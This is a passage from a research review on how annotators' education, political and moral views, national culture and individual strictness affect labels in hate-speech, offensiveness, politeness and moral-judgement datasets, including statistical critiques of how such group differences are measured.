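The reported p-value for education is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which at first makes chance seem an unlikely explanation. It comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing two lists of 20 F1 scores, one score per classifier. The test measures the largest gap between the lists in the share of scores above any single F1 value. With 20 scores in each list, this p-value corresponds to a gap of 17 in 20. For instance, 18 of the classifiers trained on the less educated group's labels might exceed some F1 value that only one of the other 20 exceeds.

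So the two sets of labels almost certainly produce classifiers with different scores, given these comments and these annotators. But this doesn't show that other people with the same schooling would produce the same difference, because the 20 scores come from retraining on the same comments, with labels drawn from the same pool of workers. Training 200 classifiers per group would probably have given a far smaller p-value without adding any annotators. Redrawing the annotators each time adds some variety, but a comment with exactly six annotators from one group gets the same six in every draw.

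Individual annotators can differ widely. In the data behind *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), 348 people labelled English tweets, and the share that each person called sexist ranged from 10.5 to 93.0 per cent. Some of this spread arose because different groups of six saw different tweets. With differences this large, six votes are too few to show reliably what an educational group thinks of any one comment. Much of this noise averages out over thousands of comments, but a few unusually strict people who labelled a lot could still shift a group's results. A better test would resample annotators, keeping each person's labels together.

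### Skill and viewpoint in one dataset

POPQUORN, the dataset from Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), can be used to compare the effect of education on a factual task with its effect on subjective ones. It contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people in the United States, recruited to match the population in sex, age and race, but not in education. According to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), 171 of the people who rated offensiveness were college-educated and 85 were not.

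The participants worked on four tasks. In one of them, 257 people rewrote workplace emails to make them more polite, and other participants then rated the originals and the new versions. For the three tasks below, Pei and Jurgens used a regression to estimate how education shifts a person's rating or score when the item, gender, age and race stay the same. Each figure is the difference from people with a high-school degree:

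| Task | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1, from 0 to 1) | +0.027 (p = 0.068) | +0.060 (p = 0.001) |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (1 to 5) | −0.015 (p = 0.509) | +0.052 (p = 0.072) |
| Politeness of emails (1 to 5) | −0.145 (p < 0.001) | −0.135 (p < 0.001) |

(The p-values may be too low, because the regression treats all of one person's answers as independent, a dispute that a later section takes up.)

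In the reading task, 459 people answered questions by highlighting words in a passage, and the score measures how many words their answer shares with a reference answer. Checking the passage can usually settle a dispute about the right answer. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 answers with imperfect scores and found eight cases in which the worker was right and the reference was wrong. Most of the graduates' advantage can therefore reasonably be called skill. But workers who lost points had mostly found the answer and highlighted too many words, so part of the advantage may be a better sense of the test's convention for how short an answer should be.

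Nothing similar can settle whether an email is polite. The 506 raters had to imagine that a colleague had sent each email and rate how polite they found it. People with a college degree gave ratings 0.145 points lower, equivalent to marking one email in seven down by a full point. This difference is modest compared with the effect of rewriting the emails, which raised their average rating from 2.8 to 3.6. Pei and Jurgens connect the education difference with social status, which tends to rise with education and may affect how people expect others to address them.

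In reading comprehension, the estimated advantage of a graduate degree is about twice that of a college degree, as one would expect if more education meant more skill. In politeness, however, people with graduate degrees were no stricter than people with college degrees. This counts slightly against the competence view, whose supporters could argue that people with degrees have spent more time in offices and are better at noticing a curt email. The evidence is weak because the estimates are statistically uncertain, but it fits a norm shared by people who went to college better than a skill that grows with study.

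Pei and Jurgens found that education had no significant effect on offensiveness ratings. They had selected mostly comments that were neither extremely offensive nor clearly harmless, because they expected background to matter most for these, so this was a fair test of education's effect. The standard error for graduate degrees is 0.029, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.005 to 0.109. If that standard error is right, a graduate degree shifts ratings by little more than a tenth of a point at most.

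The direction of the effect also varies between datasets. Classifiers trained on labels from the more educated Wikipedia annotators caught fewer attacks, which suggests that these annotators were more lenient. In POPQUORN, the more educated raters were stricter than the less educated ones when judging politeness, but about equally strict when judging offensiveness. A project that wanted to correct its labels for annotators' education would need a separate estimate of the effect for each task.

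### Accuracy as agreement with experts

Hettiachchi and colleagues did not ask their 109 annotators about education, but their study is an example of researchers treating experts' labels as the right answers. Two of the researchers, a woman and a man, labelled 14,000 tweets for sexist and misogynistic hate speech. The tweets were addressed to seven public figures who had consented to the research. A third researcher, an expert in anti-discrimination and media law, then reviewed the labels and settled disagreements. The final set had 140 tweets, of which the experts considered 50 hateful and 90 not hateful.

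Each crowd worker labelled 15 tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", then another 15 with a choice of five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech". A worker's "accuracy" was the share of their labels that agreed with the experts'. Workers on the political left scored highest:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 39 | 23 | 47 |
| Accuracy, two options | 70.3% | 57.5% | 62.6% |
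| Accuracy, six options | 68.7% | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Share labelled hateful, six options | 45.4% | 62.1% | 68.1% |

Right-leaning workers do not seem to have simply overlooked misogyny, since they flagged more tweets than left-leaning workers did. With two options, they labelled 41.5 per cent of tweets as hateful, compared with 28.9 per cent for left-leaning workers and about 36 per cent for the experts. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women need protection and have special virtues, also flagged more tweets and agreed less with the experts. Someone who labelled every tweet "not hate speech" would match the experts on about 64 per cent of the set, more than the average centrist or right-leaning worker did.

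Like a rule author's F1 score, a worker's accuracy depends on who supplies the reference labels. A worker who flags all 50 tweets that the experts labelled hateful and 30 others is 79 per cent accurate against the experts' labels, and the experts would get the same score against the worker's. Describing the worker as 79 per cent accurate therefore assumes that the experts are better judges of these tweets, which supporters of the competence view have to prove.

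Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that expert labels are not the same as ground truth. In their study, workers' accuracy against the expert labels had a strong negative correlation (−0.607) with "moral integrity", a measure of how much people want their actions to match their moral intentions. The researchers suggest that workers had to suppress their own values to match the experts. If so, the accuracy score partly measured willingness to comply, and a project that hired the highest scorers would get fewer people who insist on their own judgement.

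Carelessness could produce some of the same patterns. A person who clicks at random will choose "hate speech" half the time with two options and 83 per cent of the time with six, because five of the six are kinds of hate speech. Random answers to the questionnaires would also give middling scores on sexism and conscientiousness, which might look like real traits that go with poor labels. The researchers excluded nine workers who failed attention checks, but agreement among the rest was very low, with an alpha of about 0.15. Incompetence and a different view of hate speech may also have lowered the scores.

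Increasing the number of options on the form from two to six also raised the share of tweets labelled hateful, by 16.5 percentage points among left-leaning workers and 26.6 points among right-leaning ones. Both increases are larger than the original gap of 12.6 points between the two groups. The task-design view predicts such an effect, but the more detailed categories did not bring the groups closer together.

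A platform that has adopted the experts' standard as its policy can still use agreement with experts to identify which workers apply that policy correctly.

### What annotators learn from training

If experts label differently because of what they know, a project could try to teach other people the same things. The majority vote of the trained women in *SemEval-2023 Task 10* matched the reference labels on 96 per cent of posts, but this is weaker evidence for training than it seems, because part of their lead over crowd workers came from selection. Each woman had to pass a screening test on 200 posts before joining, apparently the same posts that the organisers used to compare the women with the crowd, so anyone who did badly on those posts never became one of the 19.

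The organisers also told the women to apply the guidelines instead of their own beliefs. The guidelines list "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" as an example of sexism, under backhanded compliments. An annotator who had always found such remarks demeaning would label it sexist, and so would one who privately thought it was kind but had learned the definition. The score of 96 per cent therefore doesn't show whether an annotator agreed with the definition or had only learned it. Training in a project with a written standard is meant to produce conformity, so this is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when people later treat the labels as evidence of what women, or experts, find sexist.

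Crowd workers also have a financial reason to conform. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine workers, separate from the 109. Most put the task instructions ahead of their own values because clients can refuse to pay. One said that "being subjective is a big no-no for me on MTurk". Another said they followed a client's rules without always agreeing that the result was hate speech.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) examined what people learn from labelling. The 25 annotators were five psychologists and five communication specialists, counted as experts, and five adolescents, five parents and five teachers, counted as non-experts. They read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the person was using, and described the person's intentions and the possible consequences.

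After a training session on the definitions, each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch. By the end, the annotators worked faster and rated their competence and confidence higher. The experts listed an average of 3.27 consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28, while the non-experts' average barely changed (from 2.45 to 2.51). On average, annotators kept about 65 per cent of their earlier technique labels.

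The study had no reference labels to show whether these changes were improvements. Agreement between annotators did not change significantly, rising from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose a little more among the experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the non-experts. People who had studied influence before may have learned more from the practice, and may also have settled on a shared professional vocabulary. In 15 cases, for example, annotators replaced the label "Liking" with "Labeling", which Markiewicz and colleagues interpret as a move from a broad, intuitive category to a more specific one.

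The researchers also gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and asked it to label the dialogues from the main round. Its labels overlapped with the annotators' by 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the examples came from the last round, and by 0.521 when they came from the first. Fine-tuning a smaller model gave a similarly small gain. But the same 25 people had also labelled the main round, so their later labels would match it better than their first attempts did even if they had only developed fixed habits during those two weeks. The gain is therefore good evidence that the annotators became more consistent, but much weaker evidence that they became better at recognising manipulation.

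Researchers could test whether training improves annotators' judgement or mainly teaches them to conform by training two groups with different guidelines, then having both label comments that neither set covers. If training improves judgement, both groups should get better at things anyone can check, such as whether a post quotes an insult in order to criticise it, and perhaps agree more with each other. If it mainly teaches conformity, each group should apply its own trainer's preferences to the new comments.

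In practice, guidelines don't remove annotators' own thresholds. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a dataset of Arabic comments labelled by three annotators for each dialect, who were chosen after three pilot rounds and all worked from guidelines describing eight types of sexism. The three annotators for one dialect labelled between 32.4 and 36.2 per cent of comments sexist, while those for another labelled between 33.2 and 55.3 per cent. If three annotators differ only in how strict they are, the majority label always matches the middle annotator's, so replacing one trained annotator with another can change the whole dataset's standard.

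## How political, moral and cultural background shifts moral and social labels

A project can adjust for strict and lenient annotators by lowering the strict annotators' ratings and raising the lenient annotators' ratings. Political and moral differences are harder to adjust for because a group that is stricter about one kind of comment is often more lenient about another. Almost all the evidence comes from people who labelled by hand.

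### Racist posts, dialect and swearing

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two studies in the United States. In the first, 641 people from Mechanical Turk rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were harmless messages in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The other five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". The researchers didn't define offensiveness because they wanted people's own opinions.

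Participants also answered questions that measured seven attitudes: support for the freedom to say offensive things, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, insistence on "correct" English, empathy and altruism. The scale for racist beliefs covers denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. The table gives correlations between three traits and the ratings, with a dash where the association was not significant:

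| Trait | Rating | Anti-Black posts | African American English | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | Offensive | −0.37 | – | +0.17 |
| Conservative politics | Racist | −0.44 | +0.08 (borderline) | – |
| Traditionalism | Offensive | −0.21 | – | +0.25 |
| Racist beliefs | Offensive | −0.51 | – | – |
| Racist beliefs | Racist | −0.57 | +0.09 | – |

Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, and the swearing more offensive. The same people rated both, so a difference between samples can't explain the reversal. Attitudes were much more weakly linked to ratings of dialect. People with stronger racist beliefs rated African American English as slightly more racist, but none of the seven attitudes was significantly associated with how offensive people found it.

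The second study had 173 participants and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. This time conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. People with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning no longer had a significant association with those ratings. The headline finding that conservatives rate anti-Black text as less toxic and African American English as more toxic therefore relies mainly on the first study for the anti-Black text and on the second for African American English.

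Sap and colleagues kept swear words and slurs out of the dialect posts in the first study, but the dialect posts in the second could contain them. Conservatives rated posts with one particular reclaimed slur as markedly more racist. Some of their reaction to the dialect may therefore have been a reaction to vocabulary they also disliked outside the dialect.

The strongest correlations in the table are partly circular. One of the anti-Black posts claims that racism against Black people "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who denies in a questionnaire that racial inequality exists will probably also deny that this post is racist, so the questionnaire and the rating partly measure the same opinion. That opinion still affects the labels, but the correlation doesn't identify a separate cause of the ratings.

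Ratings varied less with participants' race than with their attitudes. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of posts in African American English.

A supporter of the competence view could accept these results and say that people with racist beliefs make two mistakes: they overlook racism, and they mistake a dialect for abuse. The second mistake is partly factual, since a speaker of the dialect can explain what a phrase means. The mosquito bites example can't be checked this way, because traditionalists are only applying a stricter norm about swearing than other people do.

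### Why adjusting for strictness fails

In Chew and colleagues' equation, ρ is a constant that an annotator adds to every rating. The usual correction estimates this constant from the annotator's average and subtracts it. Suppose that a liberal annotator's ratings average 4 for anti-Black posts and 2 for dialect posts, while a conservative annotator's average 3 for both. (These invented numbers exaggerate the differences in the studies.) If the dataset has equal numbers of each kind of post, both annotators average 3 overall, so the correction changes nothing and their disagreement stays in the labels.

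With three anti-Black posts for every dialect post, the correction makes some labels worse. The liberal now averages 3.5 and the conservative 3, so the conservative looks half a point too lenient. Adding half a point to all the conservative's ratings gives this result:

| | Anti-Black posts | Dialect posts |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 4 | 2 |
| Conservative before correction | 3 | 3 |
| Conservative after correction | 3.5 | 3.5 |
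| Gap before correction | 1 | 1 |
| Gap after correction | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The annotators now agree more on anti-Black posts and less on dialect. Giorgi and colleagues use a score to compare how readily groups flag hate speech. It has a similar weakness, because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

Rasch models, which come from educational testing, are a more refined correction. They place the severity of each rater and the harmfulness of each item on a single scale. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, applied one to 36,400 safety ratings of AI-generated conversations. The detection rate was 39.1 per cent for Asian raters and 28.7 per cent for white raters. A severity term could remove this difference if it were the same for all content, but the researchers also found biases that were specific to certain content. To remove those,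 a model needs a separate term for every combination of group and type of content:

Yᵢⱼ = μⱼ + ρᵢ + γ(group of *i*, type of *j*)

A project can estimate γ only if it knows its annotators' politics and sorts its comments into the right types in advance. Even then, the ratings show only that the two groups differ by one point on dialect posts, so someone has to decide which group's rating gets a γ of zero.

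Bias that varies by subject might be easier to correct in labelling rules than in annotators, because most rules target one type of content. A label model that gives each source a single accuracy would give a conservative annotator's labels the same weight on every subject, but it could weight one author's rule about swearing differently from the same author's rule about racial stereotypes. Both weights would still depend on agreement with other rules, so the majority view would prevail on each subject.

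### Four groups that are equally strict

*The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection* (Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer, 2026) describes groups that clearly differ in what offends them but hardly at all in how strict they are. The researchers chose 212 controversial topics, such as guns and pornography, and wrote 12 neutrally worded sentences about each. In some, a person approves of the topic, takes part in it or encourages others to. In the rest, the person disapproves, abstains or stops others from taking part.

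About 250 crowd workers in the United States rated the sentences, each as a member of one group: believing Christians, conservatives, liberals or ecologically conscious people. They imagined overhearing the sentence in a conversation about a friend who shared their values. Five members of each group voted on every sentence, which gives it four majority labels. The percentages of sentences that each group found offensive were as follows:

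| Sentences | Christians | Conservatives | Ecologically conscious | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 28 | 24 | 29 |
| The friend lets others take part | 38 | 30 | 20 | 19 |
| The friend prevents others from taking part | 23 | 38 | 45 | 63 |

Liberals were half as likely as Christians to object when the friend let others take part, and almost three times as likely to object when the friend stopped them. A project team that compared only how often each group used the label "offensive" would conclude that the groups were nearly interchangeable.

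Wiegand and colleagues found a simple pattern behind these differences. People take offence when a sentence connects their friend with something they dislike, or separates the friend from something they like. The researchers turned this into a labelling rule and asked other members of each group how they felt about the topics. The rule reached an average F1 of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 81 for the vote of one randomly chosen group member and 42 for always choosing the commoner label. So rule authors with different values could share a rule's logic and disagree only about the list of likes and dislikes that it uses. (A later section covers classifiers that predict individual people's moral judgements.)

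Of the 2,532 sentences, 1,339 were offensive to at least one group, but only 152 were offensive to all four. These totals exaggerate the differences between groups, because the majority vote of five people is a noisy measure of a group's opinion. If every group had an independent 80 per cent chance of voting "offensive" on a sentence, all four would do so only 41 per cent of the time.

The researchers also had a second panel from each group rate 200 of the sentences, and its majority votes agreed with the first panel's at a kappa of 0.61 or more. The labels of Christians and conservatives correlated at 0.58, and those of liberals and ecologically conscious people at 0.57. Kappa and correlation are nearly equal when both sides use a label equally often, so overall the groups within each pair may differ little more than two panels from the same group would. The evidence for a difference between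 the two pairs is stronger, but the researchers deliberately chose topics that divide people, and ordinary comments would probably produce less disagreement of this kind.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

National culture could also shift labels, and many projects hire annotators from all over the world. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions, all of whom said they read and wrote English well. Each person rated 40 of 4,554 English comments, and at least three people per region rated each comment. Participants then answered a questionnaire about their moral values.

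The average offensiveness rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 4. The largest gap, 0.39 points, is about 0.3 standard deviations. Ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and the regional differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or socio-economic status.

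Half the participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller in this half, as the task-design view predicts, but still significant. This is a weak test of that view, because the definition was one sentence long and described only the top of the scale.

Two moral values helped explain the ratings: Care, which concerns avoiding harm to others, and Purity, which concerns avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. Participants scored from 1 to 5 on each. People who were one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and an extra point on Purity added 0.05. Countries' average scores had no significant effect. Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography.

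Their figures support a weaker conclusion. A difference of two points on Care, which is large on a five-point scale, shifts a rating by 0.28, less than the gap between the Arab countries and Oceania. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was larger than the individual effect, at 0.27 per point, but it was imprecise, as expected with only 21 countries. Individual differences did account for much more of the variance than country or region (see the next section), but they include everything that distinguishes one person from another, such as a habit of choosing extreme ratings, and not just moral values.

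*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same data, compared agreement within each group to agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that the group's members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1. The researchers also sorted participants into six clusters by moral values. One cluster had the highest ratio of all (1.46), but it was the only cluster significantly above 1. By this measure, region is a more reliable guide to shared judgements than moral profile.

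But agreement was low in every group. Among North Americans it was 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and between North Americans and other participants it was 0.11. Recruiting more people from one region would therefore bring in many views also common elsewhere.

The paper lists some comments that the regions labelled differently. The majority in North America found a comment about transgender athletes and feminism offensive, while the majority in Sub-Saharan Africa did not. The result was the opposite for a comment that taunts Trump supporters for defending a Christian "child predator". This resembles the reversal between racist posts and swearing, but chance may have produced much of it. These comments had the highest disagreement in the collection, and a region's majority could be based on only three people's labels. If 40 per cent of a region's population would call a comment offensive,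 three people drawn at random would produce an "offensive" majority 35 per cent of the time.

Language may also distort the comparison. Participants could answer that they did not understand a comment, and they did so about 6 per cent of the time in North America, Oceania and Western Europe, but about 2 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. The comments were in English, so native speakers are unlikely to have understood them least. Some participants elsewhere probably guessed when they were unsure, and their guesses were counted as regional opinion.

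### Party, religion and demographic traits

Most projects that record annotators' backgrounds ask about age, gender and race, but religion and politics may influence labels more. Schöpke‐Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill (2025), in *Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection*, studied how 2,180 annotators in the United States judged whether 101 social media comments were harmful. They divided background into institutional affiliation (religion and political party), values (political ideology) and identity (age, gender, sexual orientation, and race, ethnicity or place of origin). Affiliation had the greatest influence on the labels, followed by values and then identity.

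Identity's low rank fits Sap and colleagues' finding that attitudes mattered more than race. The order of affiliation and values is less informative, because party and ideology overlap heavily in the United States. If nearly all the conservatives in a sample are Republicans, a statistical model can't reliably separate the effects of the two traits. Grouping religion with party also gives affiliation two predictors, while values have only one.

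Recruiting people of different ages and genders may not produce a range of moral views. *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) examined reactions to "cancelling", the public shaming of celebrities for things they have said or done. Thirty students, 17 activists and 10 researchers labelled 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities and completed a moral questionnaire. Their moral profiles had no significant relationship with their gender, age or role.

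With 57 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. The volunteers were also mostly white, educated and interested in the subject, which probably narrowed the range of moral views. Moral values did differ significantly between regions in the far larger sample of Davani and colleagues. Background is therefore related to people's values, but a project with a few dozen annotators can't rely on demographic quotas to produce moral variety.

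Annotators' answers to the moral questionnaire were related to their ratings mainly for comments about particular celebrities. Lo and colleagues split the annotators into two moral clusters, one of which attached more importance to loyalty, authority and purity. Both clusters gave the comments an average unacceptability of 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the cluster that valued loyalty and authority more rated comments about Ellen DeGeneres as more unacceptable than the other cluster did (2.27 against 2.05) and comments about Andrew Tate as less unacceptable (1.66 against 1.78). Women gave slightly higher ratings overall than men (2.07 against 1.96), even though gender was not significantly related to moral profile.

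Annotators agreed much more on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity (an alpha of 0.50) than on whether it was acceptable (0.22). This suggests that they mostly understood the comments but disagreed about the norms.

### Who labelled the moral datasets

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used collection of about 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am". The crowd workers who wrote them were 89 per cent white. This imbalance probably has little effect on average ratings. If white and other workers differed by 0.26 points out of 5, as white and Black participants did over the anti-Black posts, reducing the white share from 89 to 60 per cent would raise the average by only 0.08 points. Individual labels close to the dividing line could still change.

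The workers wrote the norms as well as judging them, and the racial imbalance among them may matter more for which norms were written than for how they were judged. Giving more weight to under-represented workers can't add a norm that nobody wrote. Racial imbalance alone doesn't make the collection politically or religiously one-sided, though. A pool could match the country's racial make-up and still contain few religious conservatives, and that shortage would probably affect more of the labels than the racial imbalance does.

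At least three trained annotators labelled each of the 35,108 tweets in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and each of the 16,123 comments in its Reddit counterpart. Like the crowd workers who annotated texts for the eMFD, they only identified which moral values a text expressed, so their politics probably matters less here than in ratings of offensiveness. But annotators who don't share a community's values might miss an appeal to purity or authority that its members would recognise at once, and agreement scores won't show the error if the whole team makes it.

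Some newer datasets also record *rationales*, the words in a text that led the annotator to choose a moral label. Marking rationales takes more work, and the annotation teams can be very small. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,000 tweets in four languages. Two people labelled the Portuguese tweets, but the English, Italian and Persian tweets had only one annotator each.

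Differences between the English and Portuguese labels could reflect national culture, the topics of the texts or one annotator's habits, and the figures can't separate these. Texts labelled as being about harm account for 41 per cent of the English word count across the categories and 6 per cent of the Portuguese. For loyalty, the shares are 4 and 18 per cent. But the Portuguese tweets date from when Jair Bolsonaro's justice minister resigned, an event likely to prompt talk of loyalty, while most of the English ones come from a collection of offensive tweets about groups.

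Trager and colleagues also supply profiles of their annotators so that others can look for bias. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) similarly introduces a Brazilian Portuguese dataset with experts' rationales and socio-political metadata. Profiles help, but their value is limited when the team is this small. Suppose a dataset's annotators are more liberal, richer and more educated than average. The US results suggest that liberals would mark more racist content as hateful and object less to swearing, while the effect of education differs between tasks. But with one annotator per language, nobody can check whether a given label came from that person's politics, income, schooling or temperament.

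A dataset's faults do not always come from the most obvious imbalance among its annotators. Sap and colleagues note that the creators of some hate speech datasets deliberately chose liberal annotators, and researchers have found that several such datasets over-flag African American English. A shortage of conservatives is an unlikely cause, since conservatives rated the dialect as more offensive. A shortage of people who know the dialect is a more plausible cause. But adding Black annotators might not be enough to correct the over-flagging, because Black and white participants rated the dialect posts similarly.

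## How much background explains beside the person, the item and the instructions

In most hand-labelled datasets, the traits that projects record about their annotators explain only a few per cent of the variation in labels. The text explains far more, and so do stable differences between individuals that no questionnaire captured. Conservatives and liberals do label racist posts and swearing differently, with the difference running in opposite directions for the two kinds of text, but the researchers chose those texts because they expected disagreement.

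### Where the variation in labels comes from

Researchers can measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from the comments and how much from the annotators. They express each part as a share of the *variance*, the average squared distance between the ratings and their mean. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, did so for ten datasets of subjective labels. Their regression predicts each label from the annotator's recorded traits and gives every text its own baseline, so that people who happened to get nasty comments don't look strict. Seven of the ten datasets gave these shares, in per cent:

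| Task | Annotators' recorded traits | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias in posts | 3.1 | 72.7 | 24.2 |
| Toxicity of tweets | 4.5 | 56.6 | 38.9 |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4 | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| Acceptability of actions | 9.7 | 33.5 | 56.8 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9 | 29.0 | 68.1 |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6 | 24.3 | 65.1 |
| Irony | 9.1 | 19.8 | 71.1 |

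Hu and Collier summarise the share explained by annotators' traits as 1.4 to 10.6 per cent, although it was only 0.5 per cent for one set of labels from volunteers about whom little was known. The 10.6 per cent figure isn't purely demographic, because it comes from a dataset that also recorded attitudes and habits.

In a survey on the 2012 US presidential election, similar traits explained 72 per cent of the variance in how people voted. But that survey asked everyone the same question, and American voting is highly polarised. Deciding whether a tweet is hateful leaves more room for personal interpretation.

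The shares also depend on which texts a dataset contains. If it mixes vicious abuse with harmless chat, the text explains a large share of the variation in ratings, because annotators can easily tell the two apart. Pei and Jurgens mostly left extreme comments out of POPQUORN, which is probably one reason the text explains only 29 per cent of the variation in its offensiveness ratings. The 3 per cent share for background may therefore not hold for other datasets.

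The regression also assumes that each trait shifts all ratings by the same amount, so opposite differences, such as those over racist posts and swearing, can cancel out.

Between about 25 and 70 per cent of the variance had no known source. Hu and Collier suggest that personality, moral and political beliefs, and personal experience may account for some of it. Perspectivists would find this plausible, but the unexplained variance also includes carelessness and inconsistency, such as when people label the same tweet differently the second time.

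### Fifty ratings from one person

Many studies report highly significant differences between groups even though background explains little of the variation in labels. One reason is that a small effect can be statistically significant in a large dataset. Another is that many analyses treat dozens of labels from the same person as if each came from a different person.

In the POPQUORN offensiveness task, 262 participants gave 13,036 ratings, about 50 each. Pei and Jurgens fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each comment but not for each annotator. They estimated that Black annotators' ratings were 0.184 points higher than the reference group's, with a standard error of 0.045. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a *z-score* of 4.1, and anything above about 2 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

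But suppose that one of the Black annotators is simply a strict person. That strictness raises all 50 of their ratings, and the regression treats these as 50 separate pieces of evidence about Black annotators. If each person gives *n* ratings, and any two ratings by the same person correlate at *r* once the comment is accounted for, the true standard error of a group difference is larger than the reported one by a factor of

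√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation is 0.2, for example, and each person gives 50 ratings, the factor is √(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 3.3. The z-score then falls from 4.1 to about 1.3, which is no longer significant, and the 13,036 ratings provide about as much information about group differences as 1,200 independent ones. Asking each person for 500 ratings would reduce the standard error by only about 3 per cent, while recruiting ten times as many people would reduce it by about two thirds.

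Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, tested this on the real data. In an appendix, they reproduced the original regression and then gave each annotator a personal baseline as well. Every significant effect of background disappeared. These are four of the results:

| Trait | Estimated difference | Standard error before | Standard error after | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.19 | 0.045 | 0.160 | 0.24 |
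| Hispanic or Latino | −0.40 | 0.078 | 0.279 | 0.16 |
| Aged 25–29 | −0.30 | 0.045 | 0.159 | 0.06 |
| Graduate degree | +0.07 | 0.027 | 0.095 | 0.48 |

Adding personal baselines moved the estimated differences by race, age and education by no more than about 0.01, so the baselines had not absorbed them. But the standard errors grew about 3.5 times, which leaves the data compatible with large differences. For Black annotators, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so the true difference could be zero or half a point. The effect of a graduate degree on offensiveness ratings looked too small to matter in the original analysis, but it could be as large as a quarter of a point.

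Maurer and colleagues reran only the offensiveness ratings. The politeness ratings, on which people with degrees appeared stricter, used the same design, with about 50 ratings per person. If ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, an effect would have needed an original z-score of about 6.4 to remain significant, so the link between education and politeness ratings is less certain than its reported p-value suggests.

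The growth in the standard errors gives a rough estimate of 0.24 for the correlation between ratings by the same person. Combined with the variance shares above, this means that stable personal strictness accounts for about 16 per cent of all the variance in these ratings, over five times as much as the recorded traits. Davani and colleagues likewise found that individual differences outweighed country and region.

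*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) describes how one person's habits can look like a group's bias when a few annotators contribute most of the labels and some groups have few members. Labelling rules are an extreme case, because a single keyword rule may vote on 10,000 comments, but its votes are evidence about its one author, not about people of the author's age or politics in general.

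### What survived in four datasets

Maurer and colleagues' main analysis covered four English datasets of harmful language. They tested annotators' traits, features of the text such as the number of slurs, and *interactions*, which show whether a trait matters more for some texts or in combination with another trait. They gave each annotator and each text its own baseline.

With so many possible effects (455 for POPQUORN alone, which has 262 annotators), some will look important by chance. The researchers therefore used a *horseshoe prior*, a statistical assumption that pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero and has little effect on large, clear ones. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90 per cent credible interval excluded zero. Under the model, the true value has a 90 per cent probability of lying within this interval.

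| Dataset | Data analysed | Annotator traits that survived on their own |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | All 262 annotators | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | All 1,385 annotators | None |
| D3CODE (21 countries) | Two random halves of 4,309 annotators | The moral value Care, in both halves |
| Toxicity ratings by Kumar and colleagues | Three random subsets, 16 per cent of the data | Two opinions about the comment itself, in all three subsets |

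In the first two datasets, most surviving effects were features of the text. Comments with more negative words, for example, received higher ratings in both. Some interactions also survived. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and men and women reacted differently to comments that named people, such as Trump. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. An analysis of age alone would have missed these opposite patterns.

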